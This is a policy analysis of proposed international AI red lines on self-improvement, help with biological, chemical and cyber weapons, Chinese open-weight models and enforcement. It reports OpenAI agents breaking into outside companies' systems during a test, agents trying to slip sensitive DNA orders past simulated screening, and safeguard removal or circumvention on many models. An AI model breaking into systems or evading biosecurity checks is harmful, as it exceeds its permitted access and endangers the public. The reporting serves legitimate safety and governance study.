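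There is some evidence for the first part. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. Agents also seem likely to be better at problems with a clear score than at noticing a danger nobody has thought to measure.

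Chinese researchers are also interested in AI that can change itself. At the 2025 conference, Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a five-level scale for general AI. Systems at the fourth level would exceed 99% of human experts in many fields, and he argued that they should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep them safe. He thus treats some ability to change itself as part of what makes an advanced system safe, though his laboratory's later work on misevolution shows how such changes can go wrong.

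### Would a ban only give up the lead?

Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone would mainly change which company was ahead. A joint pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Self-improvement is probably even harder to police than training in general, because an agent improving a training program looks a lot like an agent fixing any other program.

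The argument about the lead is weaker than it appears because it assumes that whoever develops self-improving AI first will control it, which people who fear self-improvement doubt. Zheng made a version of this point when he called the advantage temporary. But a government that believes its rival will keep control will still fear coming second.

Company leaders have also said their reluctance to pause is conditional. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke in similar terms in February. Both remarks appear in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Companies risk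 little by making such promises while nobody can verify a pause, but breaking them would become embarrassing if somebody built verification tools.

That was the purpose of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' appeal of July 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some signatories had reservations, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes two of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

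OpenAI's experience that summer is better evidence than any of these statements. After its agents broke into outside companies' systems during a test, OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, which shows that a leading developer can slow down on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

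But the same episode shows how a badly drawn limit can fail. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. A ban on particular models or kinds of research might likewise shift work elsewhere instead of reducing it.

### Three possible red lines

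The strictest line would forbid AI from contributing to its own improvement at all. It would be simple to state and would stop the self-improvement loop early, but Anthropic and OpenAI would both be breaking it today. They would have to go back to writing most of their code by hand, and presumably any Chinese developer that uses coding agents would too. No government has proposed this. A workable version would have to exempt routine coding, which negotiators would have to define.

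The self-improvement red line that Chinese and Western scientists have signed prohibits AI systems from improving themselves without human approval. It also fits the general demands for human control from Xi and, more recently, the British prime minister. Developers can say they already respect it, since OpenAI writes that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". That is convenient for them, because the line requires little if approval can be a formality. It would require more if a named person had to approve each large training run, be able to explain how the new model was trained and tested, and hold the only key to the computers needed for the run. An AI system could then suggest improvements but could not build its successor.

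This version would still allow very fast progress, as long as someone kept approving it. People who mainly fear a system escaping its developers' control might accept that, but those who fear that progress will be too fast would also need a limit on speed, such as a minimum interval between large training runs.

The weakest line would allow self-improvement but forbid companies to keep it secret from their governments. It has the most support among American developers. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and had already said in December 2025 that the process could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic has asked, more tentatively, who around the world should know if the process begins. *Bare Minimum Mitigations*,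 by Chinese and Western researchers, recommended telling home governments about catastrophic risks, and the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register large training runs.

Disclosure is the easiest of the three to put into law, but on its own it might make a race worse. If an American company told Washington that its models had begun to train their successors, officials might respond with safety rules, or classify the work and pay for more of it. Beijing could do the same if a Chinese company reported this. This red line would do more to prevent a race if each government also had to tell the other, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations* asks only that developers tell their own governments.

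## How much help with weapons is too much?

Governments outlawed biological and chemical weapons decades before today's AI chatbots appeared, so a red line on AI help with weapons has more existing law to build on than red lines on replication and self-improvement. Chinese and Western texts broadly agree that an AI system should not enable a novice to make such a weapon, but none puts a number on how much help is too much. They also differ on which weapons they cover, whether help for experts or governments counts, and what baseline they compare the AI with.

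The wording of a red line affects whether existing models have crossed it. In the best controlled studies so far, AI made novices far better at biology tasks on a computer but did not clearly help them finish hands-on laboratory work.

### Whose ability, and at what?

The Beijing statement from IDAIS covers the widest range of people. It forbids AI systems to substantially increase the ability of "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, and an actor could be a lone extremist, a professor or a government laboratory. TC260, the committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, wrote about "non-experts". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns "low to medium resourced actors", a description that covers money and staff as well as skill.

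OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for help with weapons, because novices and experts pose different dangers. There are far more novices, and AI can teach them what an expert already knows. Experts need less help but could use that help to build something worse than any existing weapon.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it enables people with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole production process on connected equipment without human help. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its upper threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and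 applies only to new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

These policies mostly no longer single out states. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons, but its current weapons thresholds don't mention states specifically. A chatbot's refusals would do little anyway to stop a government with its own scientists and models.

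| Text | Whose ability | Which work | Which weapons | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Any actor | Design, plus whatever the two conventions forbid | Weapons of mass destruction | Not stated |
| TC260's framework | Non-experts | Design, synthesis, acquisition and use | Nuclear, biological, chemical, and missiles | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious people | Design through to use | CBRN | Not stated |
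| California's SB 53 | Anyone | Creation or release | CBRN | Public information, ignoring what only another AI model provides |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Creation | Known biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical training | Creating or obtaining, and deploying | Chemical and biological | Not stated |
| Anthropic, upper threshold | Well-funded teams | Design through to deployment | New chemical and biological | The best AI models of 2023 |
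| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Development, preparation and execution | CBRN | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's thresholds may change when the company finishes the rewrite covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI is harder to fit into the table. Each assessment considers who poses the threat, so assessors also have to weigh the user's skill. When applying the framework, the Shanghai lab puts biological and chemical risks in one area and has no area for nuclear or radiological risks. In that respect it is closer to OpenAI and Anthropic than to TC260, whose framework covers nuclear weapons. Its red line is also conditional, unlike Beijing's.

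The stage of the work matters because a model may be useful at one stage and useless at another. Beijing's main clause mentions only design. OpenAI tests whether a model provides useful information at five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. It also tests whether the model can use tools, for instance to order materials online. It concentrates on biology and uses the results as a guide to chemical weapons too, though a model could be better at chemistry than at biology.

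### A worked example

Suppose researchers give 200 novices a proxy task, a harmless exercise that resembles part of making a weapon. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use an AI model. Two of the 100 novices without AI complete the task, compared with six of the 100 with AI.

The success rate for novices rises from 2% without AI to 6% with it. That is an increase of only 4 percentage points, but it makes novices with AI three times as likely to succeed. A campaigner could truthfully report that AI tripled the success rate, and the developer could truthfully reply that 94 of the 100 people who used it still failed.

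The absolute rise is more useful for estimating damage. If 50 malicious novices attempted something as hard as the proxy task, AI would lead to about two extra successes. But making a real weapon is much harder than the proxy task. If 2 in 10,000 novices could make one without AI, and AI still tripled their chances, 6 in 10,000 could make one with it, and 50 attempts would produce almost no extra successes. A threshold based on only the absolute or the relative rise could mislead a regulator, who would also need to know how many people might try and how much harm each could do.

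Google tries to include all this by setting its threshold at "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is roughly the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause. This is the right quantity in principle, but outsiders would struggle to check the company's figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls the company's estimates "highly uncertain" because so little historical data exists.

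OpenAI's test is even vaguer. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same complaint applies to "substantially" in Beijing, "significantly" in Brussels and "greatly" in TC260's framework. Negotiators may have found these words easy to accept because they don't specify a number.

### What if the help is already public?

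If an equally helpful AI model is already public, novices without the new model can use the old one, so six in 100 succeed either way. The new model's marginal uplift, what it adds to the help people already have, is zero percentage points, and the ratio of success rates is one.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google assumes a world without generative AI. Under either baseline, the 4-point rise would still count. California's rule on public information has a similar effect. With these fixed baselines, a developer can't call its model harmless merely because a rival's is just as dangerous.

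However, Google and OpenAI do consider rivals' models when they decide on safeguards. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. According to GovAI, Anthropic has promised to keep at least its current level of protection against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

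There is a good argument for looking at marginal uplift. If dangerous help is already available to everyone, restricting one more model inconveniences honest biologists and stops nobody. But the argument works only while the older model that provides this help stays available and equally easy to misuse. The developer of a closed model could fix its safeguards later, while people will keep their copies of an open-weight model.

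Small increases in uplift can also add up. Suppose 2 novices in 100 succeed at first, and four developers then release models in turn, each enabling one more to succeed. Each developer can say that it added only one percentage point, which hardly sounds substantial, but together they have raised the success rate from 2% to 6%. Uplift has to be measured from a fixed baseline for a red line to catch this. Regulators could still consider marginal uplift when deciding what to do about a particular model.

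### What have uplift studies found?

The cheapest way to assess a model is to give it biology exam questions. This measures the model's knowledge of biology, but not how much it would help a novice, who may ask the wrong questions or fail to carry out good advice. Uplift studies measure that help by testing people, and the best ones randomly assign them to work with or without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) Earlier hands-on studies were short or very small, often with ten people or fewer. This trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, who worked on five tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plans in advance,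 and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

About 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people), so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, however. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

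A trial this small can easily miss an effect when so few people succeed. In the worked example, even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as two successes against six about 28% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 2% to 6%. The laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out the much rarer successes that worry governments.

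The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

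The second study was small too. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks. The second group can fairly be called "novices" in biology, but they are hardly typical of the public.

The two studies suggest that AI helped much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. The Beijing wording puts design first, so the computer-based results are more relevant to it, and a fourfold gain would seem substantial if it carried over to designing weapons. OpenAI's High threshold requires that novices be able to create the threat, so the disappointing laboratory results matter more there. The same model could cross the Chinese and Western scientists' line and remain below OpenAI's.

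Neither study establishes how capable models are in December 2026. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and in April 2026 the IDAIS London statement said that frontier systems were outperforming experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Researchers should repeat the trial with current models and more people, although it would be slow and expensive, and the models tested would again be about a year old by the time the results came out.

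### What the weapons conventions already forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids them to help others make such weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly bans chemical weapons, including their use, and requires members to destroy any they have. China, the United States, Britain and every EU country belong to both.

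The treaties bind states, which must stop people under their jurisdiction from doing what the treaties forbid. The chemical convention expressly calls for criminal penalties. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with China and the US voting in favour, also required all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) lists the treaties China has joined, and its laws on non-proliferation and export controls, in annexes to a white paper on arms control.

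A red line on weapons help is easier to agree on than one on replication because governments have already decided that nobody may have the finished weapons, and they only have to work out what follows for AI. They have no comparable agreement that a self-copying program is wrong in itself. The skills behind replication are also worth a lot of money to software companies, while no company would lose many customers by refusing to help with nerve agents. Neither the Chinese nor the US government would gain anything from terrorists having pathogens, whichever country's model the terrorists used.

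There is some sign that Chinese institutions see it this way. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, that proposed joint restrictions on AI use in sensitive areas related to CBRN weapons and missiles. The report called for countries to treat such uses as part of a wider set of uncontrollable risks to human survival. It proposes a consensus and is not government policy, but it addresses the subject more explicitly than Xi's speech or the conference statements from Shanghai.

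The treaties don't solve the problem of definition, though, because what they ban depends largely on purpose. They allow someone to grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but not to release it in an attack. A chatbot usually can't tell which purpose a user has. The treaties also protect peaceful scientific exchange, so a government could object that a strict rule about AI answers would block research the treaties allow.

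### Three gaps

Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, fall outside both conventions. No treaty specifically bans states from having them, although a 2005 treaty requires its members to punish individuals who make or use them. The EU Code, California's law and Google's framework all cover radiological weapons, but TC260's description of the danger and Anthropic's current thresholds don't mention them. OpenAI puts both nuclear and radiological weapons in its research category. It argues that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and scarce material, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This argument applies better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones, which need no nuclear explosion.

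A second gap concerns states that already have nuclear weapons. Read literally, the Beijing line would forbid AI systems from helping Chinese or American government scientists design a warhead, because they are "actors" too. Neither government has accepted such a limit. OpenAI avoids the issue by defining the nuclear danger as help with a threat "while remaining undetected", which hardly describes an official arsenal. A workable joint rule would probably cover only terrorists and states without nuclear weapons. The two countries have already found common ground on the separate question of whether AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

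The third gap is defensive research. People who develop vaccines and detectors need to know how a pathogen might spread or evade treatment, which an attacker would also like to know. The biological convention allows protective work, but the Beijing statement contains no exception for it. Companies have started to make their own exceptions. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, to help trusted developers build defences against pandemics. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous questions.

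Such exceptions are sensible, but they make the red line depend on who vets the users. An American company might approve a university in Boston but hesitate over one in Wuhan. If Chinese scientists could not get the defensive tools that American scientists use, the Chinese government would have reason to see the rule as another technology control. A shared list of approved laboratories might help, though each side would have to trust the other's choices.

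### Why the line on cyberattacks is different

The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that an AI system can carry out by itself, whereas the weapons line is mainly about helping people. Google's cyber threshold is instead based on how much a model helps attackers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has almost certainly crossed the Beijing line already. The company released it on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, with stronger protections against misuse, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The protections limit what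 Astra does for customers, but they don't bring it within the Beijing line, because the Beijing wording bans the ability itself.

OpenAI defends such models by arguing that they should help people find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This argument is more persuasive for software than for biology. A company can repair a program in hours and send the repair to millions of computers, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best. Google also cites automated defence as a reason not to demand the highest level of security for models with dangerous hacking skills.

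Governments also want AI with hacking skills. China and the United States each accuse the other of hacking, and neither has signed a treaty that bans cyber weapons as the conventions ban biological and chemical ones. A red line on autonomous cyberattacks would therefore limit tools that their own agencies want. The two governments might more easily agree to keep such tools from criminals, but that would restrict access to the tools without banning them.

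## Do Chinese open-weight models stay within the weapons red line?

Nobody has shown or ruled out that a Chinese open-weight model substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The best-known government tests of these models measured hacking. The few tests of biology and chemistry found that leading Chinese models outscore human experts on laboratory questions and answer most dangerous requests. Some American open-weight models do much the same, so the problem has more to do with publishing weights than with country of origin.

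### Which Chinese developers accepted the line?

Among the companies behind China's best-known models, only Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance had staff who signed the Beijing red lines. The lists that IDAIS (2025) published for its next two meetings add two people from developers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the Venice statement, which referred back to the Beijing red lines. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai statement, but it was about deception, so the signature is not evidence of StepFun's position on weapons. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba is on any of the three lists.

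Z.ai went further than most by also joining the Seoul commitments to set thresholds for severe risks. But it released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 without publishing a safety framework for it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how much help with weapons Z.ai would consider too much.

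DeepSeek is among the 17 companies that made voluntary safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. But the alliance's later promise on "frontier fields" is so vague that a company could release a model that helped with pathogens without clearly breaking it. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, also chair groups within the alliance, but their signatures did not change its member companies' commitments.

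DeepSeek and Moonshot may well oppose helping people make weapons, but neither appears to have accepted a specific limit on such help. Testing their models against the Beijing red line therefore means judging the companies by a standard that others set.

### Government tests of hacking

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers two hacking exercises.

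In the first, called ExploitBench, a model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript software with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can, repeating this for 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models were able to run any code on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

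The second exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from less than 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

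This evidence matters more for the Beijing line on autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, since it doesn't cover pathogens or nerve agents. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Such an attack could easily ruin a small business, so Kimi K3 may have crossed the line on cyberattacks even though it is far behind its American rivals.

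The scores also measure only what the models can do. The testers turned off some of the American models' safeguards to test their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Other tests of Chinese models have mostly covered the same subjects. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range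 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though with lower reliability.

Chinese models are not necessarily about half a year behind in biology too, and UK AISI warns against drawing such inferences from its results. Z.ai, for instance, specifically trained its next model to find software flaws, which would not have taught it any virology.

### What do Chinese models know about biology and chemistry?

In an early attempt to answer this question, Shanghai AI Lab reported in July 2025 that no model it tested had crossed a red line. However, the lab could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and it called for more detailed study. The lab's framework says models past the yellow line should have a controlled release, but a developer can hardly control a model's release after publishing its weights.

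According to the newsletter Import AI, the lab also found that reasoning models were generally more capable and therefore less safe. All of these models are well over a year old.

The most detailed comparison from 2026 is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* by Reflection AI, an American competitor of the Chinese developers. It gives test results for 13 open-weight models, including eight Chinese models and Reflection AI's own model, Beam. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The expert scores are approximate, and in some tests each expert answered only questions from their own field.

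| Test | Human experts | Best Chinese model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | 60.7 (GLM-5.2) | 61 |
| Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 52 |
| Advanced biology problems | 14 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 37.9 |
| General molecular biology | 33 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 48.5 |
| Chemistry related to weapons | Not given | 78.2 (GLM-5.3) | 62.4 |

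All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 60%. The test had only 100 questions, so the differences between their scores and those of the two leaders are not meaningful.

The low expert scores partly reflect strict marking. In three of the four biology tests, people and models got credit only if they chose every correct statement and no incorrect one. The chemistry test was multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

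These are still exam scores, and the virology and chemistry tests leave out the most hazardous material.

In one exercise that came closer to misuse, AI agents tried to get sensitive DNA sequences past simulated versions of the safety checks that suppliers run on orders. Kimi K3 got the highest average score, 46.2%, compared with 27.9% for Beam. The exercise used only ten sequences and nobody ordered any DNA, so it is unclear whether the agents would have fooled a real supplier.

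The test results are probably a reasonable guide to what the Chinese models know, although Reflection AI has a commercial reason to make those models look dangerous. Most of the biology tests came from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, and Reflection AI published results on which Beam did badly.

### A trial with 20 novices

Reflection AI also tested how much the models help people. Twenty participants with no scientific background, ten using Kimi K3 and ten using Beam, had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous flu virus from the past. They had no other help and did no laboratory work. An expert then scored their plans on 14 points.

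The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 group would have averaged about 1.1.

The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. Everyone had an AI model, so there was no comparison group without one. Ten people per model is also far too few to detect rare successes. If anything, one novice in ten scoring 56 is a reason to repeat the trial with many more people.

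### Do the models refuse?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the US government's most relevant test of a Chinese model for the weapons red line. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so a detailed but useless reply counted as compliance.

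CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run, and GLM-5.2 as downloaded. This fairly compares what users can get, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training.

The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, all of which could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests but never refused to build a working attack when the request mentioned no malicious purpose, and a terrorist would have reason not to mention one.

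Reflection AI compared refusals across more models, using 398 biology requests that models should refuse. None of the eight Chinese models refused more than 35.9% of them. Among the American models, Beam refused 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also refused no more than 35.9%. Nearly all the models answered almost all of the harmless biology questions, which suggests that Chinese developers could train their models to refuse more without making them much less useful to honest biologists.

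Refusals offer limited protection in any open-weight model because people can remove them after downloading it. Researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026). A model's usefulness to a determined attacker depends on how much knowledge it contains, and Beam and the best Chinese models are close on that measure.

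Closed models have weak safeguards too, but their developers can repair them after release. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways to get around the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What did developers publish before release?

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published results on coding but none on hacking or safeguards, CAISI found. Two months later, it announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners had access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests.

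The delay shows that Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, will hold back a model's weights, at least briefly, because of a dangerous ability. But its announcement was about hacking and did not extend the same caution to pathogens.

Reflection AI disclosed much more about Beam. The company's report covers biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, and outside companies ran some of the tests. But Reflection AI judged the danger by how much more help Beam gives than comparable open-weight models. Because Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and others had as much biology knowledge, the company rated Beam's contribution "immaterial", even though Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test.

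The next Chinese developer could cite Beam in the same way. The Beijing red line has no such exemption, so if Kimi K3 crosses it, Beam very likely does too.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has closed this gap. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly exclude open-weight ones. A day after Kimi K3 launched, Xi urged people in his World AI Conference speech to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

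### The case for open weights

Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model properly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few hacking tests. Public weights therefore help even critics of Chinese models find out what the models can do.

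Users also benefit, because they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. These models are also cheap to run, which helps universities in poor countries but also helps criminals. UK AISI estimated that one full run of its simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though Opus got further.

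Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

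Papadatos has the stronger argument on weapons, because having a copy of Kimi K3 does little to protect a hospital from a new virus. Vaccine researchers do benefit somewhat from open models, but a developer could give them access without giving it to everyone.

The main objection to releasing weights is that a developer can't take them back. If testers discover next year that Kimi K3 is good at helping people make a pathogen, Moonshot can stop offering it but can't delete the copies. It also wouldn't know who had the copies or what they were using them for, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* says of open-weight models in general.

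*Beyond the binary*, a paper from the European think tank CFG, rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. One compromise would be to publish the weights of most models but withhold any that score above an agreed level on biology and chemistry tests once their refusals are removed. American and Chinese developers could apply the same rule. If negotiators had set the level at human experts' scores, the rule would probably have kept the weights of several models in Reflection AI's comparison, including Beam, from being published. Negotiators would more likely choose a higher level or ask for evidence from people using the models.

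### Has a Chinese model crossed the line?

Whether Chinese open-weight models stay within the weapons red line depends on which red line is used. If Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 helped novices as much as AI did in the study of computer-based biology tasks, and the effect carried over to designing weapons, that model would cross the Beijing line. Both assumptions are guesses, but neither is far-fetched.

American companies added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that their models helped novices with biological weapons. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as about equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By the companies' standard, GLM-5.2 would probably have needed similar safeguards. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 is dangerous, since the companies didn't know whether their own models were dangerous either.

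There is no evidence that any Chinese model has reached OpenAI's High threshold, which requires that a model enable novices to create a weapon, not just design one. None of these tests provides evidence about nuclear or radiological weapons.

Chinese testers may not fill the gap soon. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT found that Chinese evaluations focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks. CAICT's own tests of 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were about coding. Shanghai AI Lab is better placed because its framework already has a category for biological and chemical risks.

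A larger uplift study could settle the question. It would compare novices who have only the internet with novices who have a leading Chinese open-weight model and novices who have an American one, both with their refusals removed. If both AI groups did far better than the internet-only group, China and the United States would each have a reason to restrict their own developers.

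## How would the red lines be enforced?

Nobody can currently enforce a red line on replication or weapons help across borders. Enforcing one would mean finding out that a model exists, testing it, judging the result, and stopping or punishing the developer. Chinese and Western scientists have proposed international rules for every step. China's regulators can already block a product, but they mostly use that power against forbidden content. American AI companies have let outsiders examine their models, but those outsiders can't block anything. If rival governments agreed on limits, they could check large training runs most easily, but a small model copying itself would be much harder to catch.

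### Finding out that a model exists

The scientists at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. They argued that a government should be able to see the most advanced AI inside its borders and stop a dangerous model from spreading or running. Registering training runs is more useful than registering models for enforcing the red lines on replication and self-improvement, since a model could do either inside the company before its release.

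China already has a register, but a company only has to join it before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. At that point, the country's 2023 rules on generative AI require the company to pass a security assessment and file details with the CAC. The rules exempt models used only internally, so a laboratory could spend months using one model to train its successor without filing anything. The EU's AI Act is closer to the scientists' idea. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model for the EU market will take more than 10^25 computing operations to train.

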